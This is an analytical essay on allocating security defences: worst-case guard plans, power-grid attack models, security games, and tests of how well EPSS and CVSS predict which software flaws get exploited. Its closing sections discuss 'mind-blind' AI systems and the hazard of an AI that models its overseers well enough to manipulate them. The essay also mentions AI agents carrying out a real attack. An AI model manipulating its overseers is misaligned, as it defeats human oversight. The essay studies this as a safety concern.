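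Small errors in the asset values do little harm. If no asset is worth more than 10% above its stated value, the true worst case is at most 10% above the cap, or about 4.1. Large underestimates are dangerous, and the worst is leaving an asset off the list. A company that can't tell whether the third asset is worth 3 or 20 can plan for 20, but this raises the lowest cap it can promise from 3.75 to 6.67. *Allocating Security Expenditures under Knightian Uncertainty* (Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled, 2019) applies info-gap analysis to defence budgets. This method looks for plans that would still be acceptable if the estimates were badly wrong, and it doesn't need probabilities.

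Mistakes about what attackers can do also matter. If they can strike two assets at once, the best plan changes to 70%, 30% and 0%, with a cap of 7.2. If they can see where the guard is each morning, randomising doesn't help, so the company should keep the guard at the first asset and accept a cap of 6.

Even a correct cap limits only the average loss from one attack. A successful attack on the first asset still causes a loss of 10. Ten attempts in a year could cause an average total loss of 37.5, and the calculation doesn't estimate how many attempts to expect.

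### The worst attack on a power grid

In a power grid, the loss from a broken line depends on which other lines are down and how the operator reroutes the electricity. Salmeron, Wood and Baldick (2004), in *Analysis of Electric Grid Security Under Terrorist Threat*, handle this with one optimisation inside another:

max over attacks *δ* [ min over power flows *p* (generation cost + cost of unmet demand) ].

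In the inner problem, the grid's operator gets the best possible result from the equipment left after attack *δ*. In the outer problem, the attackers choose the attack that makes that result as bad as possible.

People have to specify the attackers' means. In the test cases, one person can cut an overhead line, a transformer takes two people, and a substation or a bus (a junction where lines meet) takes three. Nobody in these cases can attack generators or underground cables directly.

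The program first calculates the normal flow of power and gives each component a value based mainly on how much power passes through it. It picks the most valuable set of targets the attackers could manage, removes those targets, and recalculates the flow. It then updates the values and tries a different set. The hardest cases took about 200 seconds on a 1 GHz computer.

Salmeron and colleagues tested the program on a standard model grid that supplies 2,850 megawatts. With six attackers, a plan that cut six lines left 1,373 megawatts of demand unmet, or 48%. Another plan, against a substation and three lines, left 1,258 megawatts unmet but caused a larger total loss of energy by the time repairs were finished. The researchers assumed that crews could repair a line in 72 hours but would need 768 hours for a transformer or a large substation.

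They then had the program look for the attack that would cause the largest total loss of energy. It found that attacking a substation, a transformer in another substation and a single line would cause a loss of 557,712 megawatt-hours. When they treated both substations as impossible to damage, the worst attack it could find would cause a loss of 272,160 megawatt-hours, about half as much.

This analysis depends on the defender's values but not on the attackers' motives. Measuring damage by energy lost over time instead of power lost at once changed which attack was worst. The tests also gave every megawatt of unmet demand the same cost, whether it would have supplied a hospital or a car wash. The model can use different costs for different customers if someone specifies them.

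This result is weaker than the cap for the three assets because the program doesn't always find the worst attack. Another attack might cause a loss of more than 272,160 megawatt-hours even with both substations protected. The model also leaves out cascading failures just after the attack and assumes that the grid's control computers are secure. Which components look critical depends on the assumed number of attackers, so Salmeron and colleagues suggest protecting those that stay critical over a wide range of numbers.

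Later work improved the method and applied it to other problems. Salmeron, Wood and Baldick (2009) extended it to large grids in *Worst-Case Interdiction Analysis of Large-Scale Electric Power Grids*. Their procedure finds the worst attack if one assumption holds, which they checked by experiment. In *A Two-Sided Optimization for Theater Ballistic Missile Defense*, Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2005) chose where to station missile interceptors to minimise the worst damage an enemy could do. In *Resource Allocation in Two-Layered Cyber-Defense*, Atkinson and Kress (2023) modelled computer networks in which an outer layer, such as the mail server, shields sensitive files, and both attacker and defender have limited resources and capabilities.

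### Security games

Worst-case allocation treats every attacker as if he wanted to cause the largest possible loss. Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson (2007), in *Choosing What to Protect*, instead study a defender who doesn't know what the attacker values. In a 2005 summary of the same research, Bier criticises an earlier model for assuming that attacker and defender value targets identically. She points out that a famous landmark may attract terrorists far more than the damage alone would explain. This would be a serious objection to a forecast, but a worst-case plan only sets an upper limit on the loss, which holds even if attackers care about something else.

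A defender who knows what attackers value can often do better. In a *security game*, each target has one value for the defender and another for the attacker, and guarding a target always helps the defender and hurts the attacker. Police at Los Angeles airport have used such a game to schedule checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US air marshals have used one to assign marshals to flights. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) compares the plans that result from different versions of the game.

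If the attacker's gain always equals the defender's loss, the worst-case plan and the equilibrium plan (the defender's best plan against an attacker who also plays his best) are the same. Otherwise they can differ. In one of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples, three targets appeal equally to the attacker, but catching him is worth 1 to the defender at the first target, 2 at the second and 3 at the third. The equilibrium plan guards each target a third of the time. The worst-case plan, which guarantees the defender the most, guards them 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11 of the time.

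Suppose the company with three assets believes that an attacker values them at 3, 6 and 10, the reverse of its own losses. The equilibrium plan then guards the third asset 62.5% of the time and the second 37.5%. The attacker finds these two equally attractive, so a tiny shift of the guard's time towards the second leads him to attack the third. The table compares the company's expected loss if its belief is right with its expected loss if the attacker really wants only the first asset.

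| Plan | Belief is right | Attacker wants only asset 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 3 | 3.75 |
| Equilibrium, based on the belief | about 1.1 | 10 |

Using the equilibrium plan leaves the company almost 2 better off if its belief about the attacker's values is right, but more than 6 worse off if it is wrong. If these are the only two possibilities, the company should use the plan only when it is at least 77% sure of its belief.

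Korzhyk and colleagues mainly studied a different uncertainty, whether attackers watch the defender before they choose a target. They prove that this often doesn't matter. If a patrol can always skip some of its targets and cover the rest, any plan that is best against an attacker who has learned the odds that each target is guarded is also an equilibrium plan against one who hasn't. Air marshals don't meet this condition, because they have to fly complete tours. The result can also fail when attackers strike several targets at once. Even where it holds, the defender has to know what attackers value.

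Attackers also differ in their attitude to risk. *The Role of Risk Preferences in a Multi-Target Defender-Attacker Resource Allocation Game* (Zhang, Zhuang and Jose, 2017) finds that a defender who wrongly treats attackers as indifferent to risk suffers much more damage, especially if the attackers like taking risks. *Robust Strategy against Unknown Risk-averse Attackers in Security Games* (Qian, Haskell and Tambe) looks for plans that work when the defender doesn't know how strongly attackers dislike risk. The worst-case cap doesn't depend on attackers' attitudes to risk, since it already covers both reckless and timid choices.

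### Accidents and attackers who adapt

Where a fire starts doesn't depend on where the guard is. If fires are equally likely at each of the three assets and the guard can put them out, the company should keep the guard at the first asset. The average loss from a fire is then (0 + 6 + 3)/3 = 3, compared with 3.5 under the worst-case plan. But an attacker who learned that the guard never moved could attack the second asset and cause a loss of 6.

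Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, find the same pattern more generally. A defender should concentrate resources on the sites where they do the most good when the threat is chance, but spread them to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites when the threat is an adversary. Both rules differ from the common practice of dividing resources in proportion to some measure of risk, which gave a cap of 4.74 in the three-asset example.

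Some threats mix targeted and random attacks. Suppose a share *q* of attacks come from people who study the guard's habits and do as much damage as they can, while the rest hit the three assets at random. The average damage is 3(1 − *q*) + 6*q* if the guard stays at the first asset, and 3.5(1 − *q*) + 3.75*q* under the worst-case plan. The worst-case plan is better once *q* is above 2/11, or about 18%. Shan and Zhuang (2013) analyse such mixtures in detail in *Hybrid defensive resource allocations in the face of partially strategic attackers*.

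Many official methods treat deliberate attacks as if they were chance events. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, criticises methods that US agencies use to decide which infrastructure to protect from terrorists. These methods multiply the chance of an attack on a target by the chance that it succeeds and by the damage it would do.

The first number depends on what the defender does. Suppose 80% of past attacks hit the company's first asset and 10% hit each of the other two. With no guard, every attack succeeds, so the scores are 8, 0.6 and 0.3, and the company posts the guard full-time at the first asset. Attackers then switch to the second. A year later the second asset has the highest score, so the company moves the guard there and leaves the first, which is the most valuable, unguarded. Each time, the formula is correct for the previous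 year's attacks, so the guard's position is always a year out of date.

Multiplying the average chance of attack by the average damage can rank targets wrongly even if attackers don't respond to the defence. Suppose a storage tank is full on half of all days, when an attack would do 10 units of damage, and empty on the rest, when it would do none. Attackers who know the schedule strike only when the tank is full, on 20% of all days. The formula gives an expected loss of 0.2 × 5 = 1 a day, but the true figure is 0.2 × 10 = 2. A warehouse with the same chance of attack, where an attack always does 7 units of damage, scores 0.2 × 7 = 1.4. The formula therefore ranks the warehouse above the tank, although the tank's expected loss is higher.

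SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes Cox's preferred alternative, in which the defender predicts an attacker's best response to each possible defence and chooses a defence accordingly. The grid study also puts one optimisation inside another, but in its model the attackers move first and the grid's operator responds. Salmeron and colleagues left it to future work to add a defender who chooses protection in advance. Predicting an attacker's response normally requires knowing what he wants. Worst-case allocation avoids this requirement by assuming the most damaging response, which a mind-blind system can calculate.

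### The cost of not knowing

In Bier and colleagues' model, an attacker sees the defences, multiplies each target's value to him by the chance of success, and attacks the target with the highest result. The defender knows only how likely each possible value is. Even this vague knowledge can change the best plan, because securing one asset too well can divert the attacker to another whose loss would harm the defender more.

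Suppose a company has a laboratory worth 10 and a warehouse worth 6. Attacks on the laboratory succeed half the time, and the company can't improve that. An attacker's value for each building is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If attacks on the warehouse succeed 40% of the time, he chooses the warehouse with probability 40%, and the company's expected loss is

0.4 × 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3.96.

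Now suppose someone offers the company free locks that cut the chance of success at the warehouse to 10%. The attacker then chooses the warehouse only 10% of the time and the laboratory more often, which raises the expected loss to 4.56, so the company should refuse the locks. A worst-case calculation can't show this, because the worst case is an attack on the laboratory, which causes a loss of 5 with or without the locks.

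If the warehouse and the laboratory had separate owners, each would probably choose the locks. Bier explains that each owner would gain by pushing attackers towards the other, which can lead to a "security race" in which both spend too much. A single planner who counts everyone's losses avoids this, so who supplies the asset values can matter as much as the values themselves.

In the same model, it is often optimal to leave less valuable assets undefended, as the worst-case plan does with the company's third asset. Politicians find this hard to accept. Bier reports that a US Congress formula guaranteed every state 0.75% of certain terrorism-preparedness grants, so 40% of the money was split equally regardless of risk. Reserving 10% of the guard's time for the third asset would raise the company's cap from 3.75 to about 4.1.

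Not knowing attackers' goals hurts the defender most when there are many targets of similar value. One guard shared among 100 assets worth 10 each lowers the cap only from 10 to 9.9, while a defender who knew which asset the attacker wanted could save it. Bier and colleagues find that when the defender can't tell the targets apart and there are enough of them, it isn't worth defending any, because the chance of an attack on each is too small to justify the cost of protecting it.

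Information about attackers can correct such a plan. Bier gives the example of a country with both mosques and synagogues, where attackers are much more likely to choose a synagogue. The best plan is often to guard only the synagogues, possibly even if the government values them less than mosques, and no list of asset values could lead to that result. Wang and Bier (2012), in *Optimal Defensive Allocations in the Face of Uncertain Terrorist Preferences*, try to get such information by asking experts to rank targets, then working out how much weight terrorists would have to give each feature to produce those rankings.

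A defender may gain more from knowing how attackers choose targets than from knowing which targets they prefer. In *On the Value of Terrorist's Private Information in Government's Defensive Resource Allocation*, Nikoofal and Gümüs compare the value of learning whether an attacker takes defences into account with the value of learning which target he prefers if he doesn't. They conclude that the first is generally more valuable, because defences can steer an attacker who takes them into account but have little influence on where a fixed attacker strikes. Both kinds of information lose their value when the budget is large enough. However, their model assumes that attackers who respond to defences value targets as the government does, so the comparison leaves out attackers who adapt and want something unexpected, who are the hardest to plan for.

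### Deterrence, deception and bargaining

Worst-case allocation assumes that the attacker always attacks, so it can't show when a defence would deter real attackers. In Bier and colleagues' model, the attacker attacks only if he expects to gain more than a threshold *K*, which accounts for the effort of the attack, the risk of retaliation and whatever else he could have done instead.

Suppose *K* is 3.6 and the attacker values the three assets as the company does. Under the worst-case plan, his best expected gain is 3.75, so he attacks. If the company pays for 5% more guard time, that gain falls to about 3.56 and he doesn't attack. The worst-case calculation would show an improvement of 0.19, but the company's expected loss actually falls by 3.75. The company needs an estimate of *K* to see this larger benefit.

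A higher *K* justifies more protection only up to a point. Bier explains that when *K* is low, raising it makes defences more useful because they can be enough to make attackers give up. When *K* is already high, attacks are rare and defences add little, which is why countries spend little on defending themselves against allies.

Deception requires even more knowledge of the attacker. A company might set up a *honeypot*, a computer that looks as if it holds secrets but doesn't, and hope that intruders waste their time on it. In a worst-case calculation, the honeypot has no value, because the most damaging attacker ignores it. To decide whether it is worth building, the company has to predict what intruders will believe.

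Whether to keep defences secret is less clear-cut. In Bier and colleagues' basic model, the defender does better by announcing its defences, because this steers attackers towards less damaging targets. But Bier notes exceptions, such as attackers who work out which assets are valuable by seeing which ones are guarded. The company with three assets can publish its odds without breaking the cap, but a stranger could tell from them which asset it values most.

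Bargaining depends on what the attacker wants. A government can threaten to retaliate or offer aid to groups that stay peaceful, and a company can reward hackers for reporting flaws instead of using them. None of these lowers the worst case, because the worst attacker ignores threats and refuses every offer. Bier suggests that when there are too many targets to protect individually, making attacks harder or riskier may work better. Worst-case allocation also achieves least in those cases.

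## Checking a ranking against what attackers did

Once defenders have ranked the flaws in their systems and spent their budget, they can compare the ranking with the attacks that followed. Researchers have records of attacks on thousands of software flaws, so they can measure how well technical facts alone would have predicted which flaws attackers used.

### Coverage and efficiency

In *Improving vulnerability remediation through better exploit prediction* (2020), Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues judge a ranking mainly by two numbers. *Coverage* is the share of exploited flaws that the defender fixed. *Efficiency* is the share of the defender's fixes that went to exploited flaws.

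Suppose there are 10,000 flaws and attackers exploit 500 of them. A team fixes 1,000 flaws, including 300 of the exploited ones. Its coverage is 300/500 = 60% and its efficiency is 300/1,000 = 30%. A team that picked 1,000 flaws at random would fix about 50 of the exploited ones, for a coverage of 10% and an efficiency of 5%.

The first team beats chance by a factor of six on both measures, and the two factors always agree. Random choice gives a coverage equal to the share of flaws fixed and an efficiency equal to the share exploited. With *N* flaws, *E* of them exploited, *F* fixed and *H* both exploited and fixed, each measure therefore beats chance by a factor of

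*HN*/(*EF*) = (300 × 10,000)/(500 × 1,000) = 6.

This factor has to be considered together with the share of flaws the team fixes, because a team that fixes half of all flaws can do at most twice as well as chance. Ordinary accuracy is a poor measure because a team that fixes nothing makes the right decision for 95% of the flaws in this example.

### How well severity predicts attacks

Of the widely used scores, the CVSS base score is probably the closest to a ranking that ignores what attackers want. It reflects how an attacker could reach a flaw and what they could then read, alter or stop, but not whether anyone wants to. Its designers meant it to describe severity, but many organisations use it to decide what to fix first.

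*My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (Allodi and Massacci, 2013) tested it with a case-control design, the method that linked smoking to lung cancer. The cases were 1,277 flaws that the security company Symantec had seen attackers exploit. Allodi and Massacci drew 400 random samples from the National Vulnerability Database, matched to the cases by the kind of damage a flaw allows, because comparing the cases with all other flaws could mislead if Symantec doesn't watch some kinds of software at all.

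In a typical sample, attackers had exploited 5% of the flaws that scored 6 or more and 1.4% of those that scored less. The difference is small but unlikely to be due to chance. About three-quarters of the flaws with no recorded attack also scored 6 or more, so the score was particularly bad at identifying flaws a defender could ignore. Matching the samples by damage may have made the score look less useful than it is, because the score partly measures damage.

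Allodi and Massacci repeated the test on two narrower groups. Among flaws with published demonstration code, the gap between higher and lower scores grew from about 3.5 percentage points to 10.5. Among flaws in attack kits sold on the black market, it was 62 points.

Jacobs and colleagues cite earlier research that found fixing the most severe flaws first was no better than picking at random. In their own data, on about 76,000 flaws published between 2009 and 2018, the result seems to depend on the cutoff. Fixing everything that scored 9 or more would have given 49% coverage and 18% efficiency, about 3.2 times as good as chance. Fixing everything that scored 4 or more would have given 5.7% efficiency, barely above the 5.5% expected by chance. The payment card industry's rules require merchants to fix everything above 4. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) uses a smaller sample,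 and its figures for a cutoff of 9 work out to about twice as good as chance.

### Predicting exploitation directly

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will try to exploit a published flaw in the next 30 days. FIRST, an international forum of security teams, publishes new estimates every day.

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System. It was trained on 6.4 million records, each showing that sensors had detected an attempt to exploit a particular flaw on a particular day. The sensors included decoy computers and intrusion detectors on company networks. An attempt counted whether or not it succeeded. Over six and a half years, the sensors detected attempts on 12,243 of 192,035 published flaws, or 6.4%.

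The model had 1,477 inputs for each flaw. Most described the flaw itself, with 1,096 identifying the software's maker, 188 the type of programming error, 147 the words in the flaw's description and 15 its CVSS details. Only 13 directly recorded attention from attackers or researchers, such as published exploit code, mentions on Twitter, or inclusion in hacking tools and lists of notable flaws. These counts don't show how much each input contributed.

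The program learned from these inputs by building a series of decision trees, each meant to correct the errors of the trees before it. Jacobs and colleagues then compared its predictions with attacks in December 2022. The table also shows how some simpler rules would have done.

| Which flaws to fix | Share of all flaws | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those that need no account or password | 70% | 88% | 5% |
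| Those that allow code execution | 17% | 48% | 11% |
| CVSS score of 9.1 or more | 15% | 34% | 6% |
| Highest EPSS scores, with the same effort | 15% | 90% | 24% |
| EPSS probability of 36% or more | 3.5% | 68% | 79% |

The code-execution rule is a rough test of ranking by convergent primitives. Its coverage was 2.8 times the 17% expected from random choice, a slightly better ratio than the CVSS rule's. EPSS did far better than both rules and required no more work.

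Two versions have followed, in March 2025 and June 2026. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, by Empirical Security, the company that builds the model, reports a score of 0.633 for version 5 and 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. A perfect ranking would score 1 and a random one about 0.025. Version 3 scored 0.78 in the 2023 paper on what seems to be a similar scale, but with different flaws and attacks, so the lower scores since then don't mean that the system has got worse. Outsiders would find this hard to check because FIRST doesn't share the underlying data, the model or its code, as Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025) note in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*.

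Outsiders can still test the published scores. In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) took flaws published between mid-March and December 2025 and looked up the scores each had 30 days after publication. They then counted how many of 40 flaws that later entered CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEV) were in the top 5% by EPSS and by CVSS. The top 5% by EPSS included 16 and the top 5% by CVSS included 5, while a random 5% would have included about two.

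Of the flaws published in the first three months of 2026, 11 later entered the catalogue. The CVSS selection included four of them and the EPSS selection three. These numbers are too small to show that the order has changed, and CVSS's result was partly luck. At a score of 9.8, 1,434 flaws tied for the last 589 places in its selection, and Martinuz and Ceravolo filled those places by date of publication. Breaking the tie another way could have given CVSS anything from one to five of the 11. In both periods, more than half of the flaws that later entered the catalogue were in neither selection.

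### Taking away the signs of attackers' interest

EPSS uses both technical facts and evidence that people are already interested in a flaw, so its success doesn't show how well a system could do without information about what attackers want. Jacobs and colleagues came closer to testing this in a 2020 study by training separate models on different kinds of input and comparing each with the record of exploitation.

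| What the ranking used | Coverage | Efficiency | Times as good as chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS score of 9 or more, no training | 49% | 18% | 3.2 |
| CVSS details, with training | 50% | 19% | 3.4 |
| Phrases describing the flaw, with training | 46% | 24% | 4.2 |
| Published exploits, with training | 28% | 71% | 12.7 |

The first three rankings perform roughly as well as technical facts allow. They catch about half of the exploited flaws, but about four in five of the fixes they recommend are for flaws with no recorded attack. Training on attackers' past choices barely improved on the plain CVSS cutoff.

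The list based on published exploits was much more efficient, partly because it was much shorter. A shorter list based on severity wouldn't have matched it, though. Fixing only the flaws with the maximum severity score of 10 had an efficiency of 17%, slightly worse than fixing all those that scored 9 or higher.

The advantage disappears when a defender wants to catch more than half of the exploited flaws. Beyond that point, the three trained models performed about equally well, with CVSS slightly behind. Only about half of all exploited flaws had any published exploit code, so a defender could not have used such code to find the rest. A defender using a model with every kind of input would have had to make about 7,900 fixes to reach 70% coverage, an efficiency of about 37%.

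Two of the inputs to this test may have made the technical rankings look better than they should. The CVSS inputs included the "temporal" score, which can reflect whether exploit code exists. The descriptive phrases came partly from web pages about each flaw, and people may have written some of those pages after attacks had begun.

It is also debatable whether a mind-blind system has to ignore published exploit code. A program can test whether the code works without any information about who wrote it or why. Publishing the code also makes the attack easier for everyone else. Jacobs and colleagues couldn't tell whether contributors to Metasploit, a public collection of ready-made exploits, are good at guessing which flaws attackers will use, or whether attackers use those flaws because Metasploit makes it easy. If ease is the main reason, much of the predictive power of published exploits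 comes from how easy they make an attack, which a machine could estimate from the tools available.

A second hint comes from selections that Martinuz and Ceravolo also made seven days after each flaw was published, when less evidence of interest had built up. Of the 22 flaws from 2025 that entered KEV between days 8 and 30, EPSS and CVSS each caught ten. EPSS still did better over the following six months, catching 23 of 60 flaws while CVSS caught 14.

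EPSS scores can change quickly. For one flaw from December 2025, the EPSS estimate of its chance of exploitation rose from 3.5% a week after publication to 64% after 30 days, presumably because new evidence had appeared. In the same period, its CVSS score fell from 9.9 to 8.8, below the cutoff, because a different organisation's assessment took precedence. CISA added the flaw to KEV in March 2026.

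### Statistics about events or a model of attackers?

EPSS is trained on sensor records to learn which kinds of flaw people try to exploit most often, much as an insurer learns which districts have the most hail damage. It contains no description of attackers. The records show the days when somebody tried to exploit a flaw, but not who it was or what they wanted. They don't separate criminals from researchers running tests, though Jacobs and colleagues believe that researchers cause only a small part of the activity. On this view, a mind-blind system could use EPSS as it would use weather records.

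But attackers, unlike hail, choose their targets. A program that predicts those choices well reflects something about what drives them, even if its predictions don't show what that is. EPSS's developers chose some of its inputs with attackers' preferences in mind. They included the type of error because attackers may find some types more attractive, and the software's maker because attackers may prefer widely used products.

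Allodi and Massacci found a pattern that fits this second view. Among exploited flaws that take moderate effort to use, those that allow serious damage outnumbered those that allow medium damage nine to one, but among exploited flaws that are easy to use, the two groups were about the same size. Allodi and Massacci suggest that attackers make extra effort only when the return is worth it. This is Herley's condition that the expected gain must exceed the cost. A program trained on the same records could use the pattern without representing gain or cost.

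EPSS predicts what people will do, so it isn't mind-blind in the strict sense. It isn't a full attacker model either, because it averages over whichever attackers its sensors detect. This would matter if banks found a way to stop all ransom payments. Someone with an attacker model could predict that criminals would lose interest in flaws useful mainly for extortion, while EPSS would keep scoring those flaws highly until its sensors recorded fewer attacks.

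The strict definition may be stricter than safety requires. Kumar and Garrabrant worry about a system that can predict its overseers well enough to manipulate them, and a table of exploitation rates would do little to help a system do that.

Exploitation records also can't replace an attacker model for unpublished flaws. The first version of EPSS had only 16 inputs, and Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* explains that this version was designed to run in a spreadsheet. A company could therefore use it to score a flaw it had kept secret. Later versions run centrally and score only published flaws. A machine that discovers thousands of new flaws has no exploit code, online discussion or attack records for them, so it has to start from technical facts.

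### What the record shows in 2025 and 2026

Google counts *zero-days*, which are flaws that attackers exploit before a fix is publicly available. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports 90 for 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. About 35% were memory errors, such as writing outside reserved memory. Attackers most often used zero-days to run their own code on a remote machine, and next most often to gain more privileges on a machine they had already entered.

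Both abilities are convergent primitives, so this supports ranking by capability, but the support is limited because the count includes only exploited flaws. Measuring how well "allows code execution" predicts a zero-day attack would also require knowing how many similar flaws nobody attacked.

Position in a network seems to matter as well. Of the 90 zero-days, a record 43 were in products made for organisations, including 21 in security and networking equipment. Such equipment often has broad access to the network behind it, which a machine could work out from a network plan. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the total. Charrier and colleagues think this is partly because browser defences are stronger, but also because attackers have become better at hiding.

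For the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to companies that sell surveillance tools than to traditional state espionage groups. It linked nine others to criminals after money. A ranking of flaws by capability would not have revealed this shift in attackers. The record of attackers is also incomplete, since fewer than half of the zero-days have been attributed to anyone, according to SecurityWeek's *Google*, a report on the same figures.

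Attacks may also be coming sooner after a flaw becomes public. Charrier and colleagues report that the gap between disclosure and widespread exploitation by several groups linked to China is shrinking, but they don't give a figure. Martinuz and Ceravolo's data allow a rough measurement. Of the 2025 flaws they followed, 132 entered KEV within 210 days of publication, 70 of them (53%) within the first week. For the first quarter of 2026, the figure was 27 of 44 (61%). The two sets of flaws are too different to establish a trend, but in both, a defender who waited a week for evidence of attacks would have acted after most of the listings. The attacks began even earlier, because CISA adds a flaw to KEV only after someone has exploited it.

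Waiting for flaws to appear in the KEV catalogue also misses most attacks. In the December 2022 test by Jacobs and colleagues, fixing only the flaws in KEV meant fixing 0.5% of all flaws. Attackers tried to exploit 53% of the fixed flaws that month, but those made up only 5.9% of all the flaws they tried to exploit. Fixing the flaws in Metasploit instead raised these figures to 60% and 15%, but required about twice as many fixes.

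It is less clear how much AI has changed the record. In March 2026, Charrier and colleagues forecast that attackers would use AI to find flaws and write exploits faster. The break-in at Hugging Face in July showed that AI agents can carry out a real attack, but one case isn't enough to tell how much faster attacks have become in general. If AI makes exploits much cheaper to write, more flaws will meet Herley's condition, and records from before 2026 will become a worse guide to which flaws attackers choose.

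In April 2026, NIST stopped routinely adding its own severity score to flaws in its public database that had already been scored by the organisation that registered them. It also set aside its backlog of unanalysed flaws published before March 2026, which it will analyse only as resources allow. The source of the scores can change how well CVSS performs. When Martinuz and Ceravolo removed the CVSS scores that came from organisations other than NIST, the number of later KEV entries that CVSS caught fell from five to one for 2025, and from four to none for early 2026.

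These changes make it harder to keep technical facts separate from information about attackers. NIST gives priority to flaws in KEV, so a flaw that attackers have used is more likely to have a detailed technical record. A system trained on the database could treat a detailed record as a sign of danger. It would then be using information about attackers, even if its developers had removed every input that mentioned an attack.

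### Unobserved attacks and attackers who react

All these comparisons count a flaw as unexploited if no attack on it was recorded. In the example with 10,000 flaws, suppose attackers had secretly exploited another 250, and the team had fixed 20 of them. The team's true coverage would be 320/750, or 43%, instead of 60%, while its efficiency would rise from 30% to 32%.

The missing attacks are unlikely to be a random sample. Jacobs and colleagues explain that most of their sensors detect only attacks that someone has already described. The sensors also sit mainly where company networks meet the internet, so they are poorly placed to detect attacks on factory controls, medical devices or cars. Google's count has a similar gap, since most routers and security appliances can't run the software that detects intruders. Flaws that attackers can reach over the internet may therefore look more dangerous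 than others partly because more sensors are placed to detect attacks on them.

Targeted attacks are especially easy to miss. Allodi and Massacci limit their conclusions to ordinary users and companies, who are rarely worth a targeted attack. They add that a nuclear power plant should worry about any flaw with working demonstration code, because even a crash could cause a national emergency. Coverage and efficiency give the same weight to an attack that stops a power station as to one that sends spam from a home computer.

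A ranking can also change the behaviour it predicts. If every company fixes the flaws with the highest EPSS scores, attackers have a reason to move to lower-ranked flaws, like the attackers in Cox's formula who switched to the unguarded asset. A correct warning can then look wrong, because companies fixed the flaw and attackers gave up on it. The EPSS records reduce this problem a little because they include failed attempts. Automated attacks on a flaw that most companies have fixed still appear in the records, but an attacker who checks whether the flaw is fixed and then goes elsewhere may not.

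Attackers could try to influence the scores. Version 3 of EPSS counted Twitter posts about a flaw without checking their content or filtering out bots, so someone might have been able to push a harmless flaw up the list to waste defenders' time. A ranking based only on technical facts is harder to manipulate this way, but if its rules are public, attackers can calculate it too and look for useful flaws just below the cutoff.

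## Whether asset values bring a model of minds back in

Two identical servers, one holding the payroll and the other made-up test records, get different ranks only after a person says which matters more. That judgment gives the system information about what people want. If a mind-blind system may hold no model of what anyone wants, a list of asset values seems to break the rule. A success test seems to break it too, since somebody had a reason for choosing that test over others.

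Kumar and Garrabrant raise this difficulty against their own proposal. A city's transit system is for people to use, so it is hard to specify the task without saying something about them. Even an abstract puzzle can contain information about whoever set it, especially if they adjusted it to represent a problem that people care about. A search for every path to "asset 1" is a puzzle of this kind, because the owner built it around the things she is afraid of losing, even though it looks like pure mathematics.

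### How much a useful system has to know about people

Rohin Shah of DeepMind argues more generally that avoiding human models limits how useful an AI system can be. A system could behave in an enormous number of ways, and people want only a few of them. Each bit of information about what people want halves the number of candidates, so the most useful systems will be those that get the most bits and interpret them correctly. A system with that much information understands people very well and can therefore model them. Shah doubts that developers would accept less useful systems unless they coordinated closely or one of them was far ahead of the rest.

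Some security tasks need few of these bits. A request to classify hens as geese picks one of 999,000 pairs of categories, which takes about 20 bits. The answer is a set of about 27 positions among 93 million, which takes roughly 600 bits to write down. A person supplies the 20 bits, and the search computes the answer from the network and some sample images. Shah's argument is about information on what people want, but this search mostly needs information about a machine.

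The argument is stronger for a clerk's fraud, or for a pipeline that managers shut down as a precaution. People can write a rule for each case, but a long enough list of rules would be a fair description of how the company's staff think.

Another critic in the same discussion doubts that anyone can avoid human models completely, because almost every practical concept reflects human interests. He isn't sure that even quantum field theory is an exception. The reply is that the aim was to avoid particular hazards, such as a system that manipulates its operators, not to remove every human trace. A definition of "human-independent" that permits only fundamental physics is therefore the wrong one, and people should go back to those hazards.

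This seems right, but it turns a strict rule into a matter of degree. Another participant gives the example of a police analyst who trains a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve. The model contains information about people, but nobody would expect it to start planning crimes that detectives couldn't solve. The risk depends on how much a system could do with the information it has.

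### What the numbers 10, 6 and 3 disclose

The company with one guard valued its three assets at 10, 6 and 3 million dollars. Suppose it gives a system only these three numbers. If each value can be any whole number from 1 to 10 million dollars, there are 1,000 possible lists, so the list contains at most about 10 bits. The system can use it to predict that the owner would rather lose asset 3 than asset 2, and asset 2 than asset 1. In that narrow sense the system has a model of what she wants, so it isn't mind-blind under the strict definition.

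The list doesn't show why she ranks the assets in this order, whom she trusts, or how she would respond to a threat. The weights could be the same for paintings, patient records or barrels of fuel. A thermostat set to 20 degrees also records what a householder wants, and it uses that setting without being able to explain or persuade her. The solver that places the guard uses the weights in the same way.

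The company could disclose even less. Multiplying all three weights by the same number doesn't change the guard's schedule, so the company needn't reveal dollar amounts. The schedule also stays the same if the third weight is anything from 0 to 3.75.

The list is more dangerous if stolen, because a blackmailer would know from it which asset to threaten first. The company should protect the list even if the system itself can do no harm with it.

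### Asset names, network logs and staff email

A system usually receives more than three numbers. The table compares inputs by what they add to a search for attacks and what they could reveal about people.

| Input | Use in the search | What it could disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Weights only | Ranks the losses | A few of the owner's choices |
| Asset names | Makes the report easier to read | The kind of business and what it fears |
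| Network logs | Show connections missing from the plan | Working hours, holidays, who works with whom |
| Staff email | Shows informal procedures and shared passwords | What people believe, whom they trust, how they write |

How much a name reveals depends on what the system has already learned. A language model can connect "payroll" with salaries, pay days and the people who handle them, while a program that has never processed English cannot. To prevent this, the company can replace the names with codes, then restore the names in the report.

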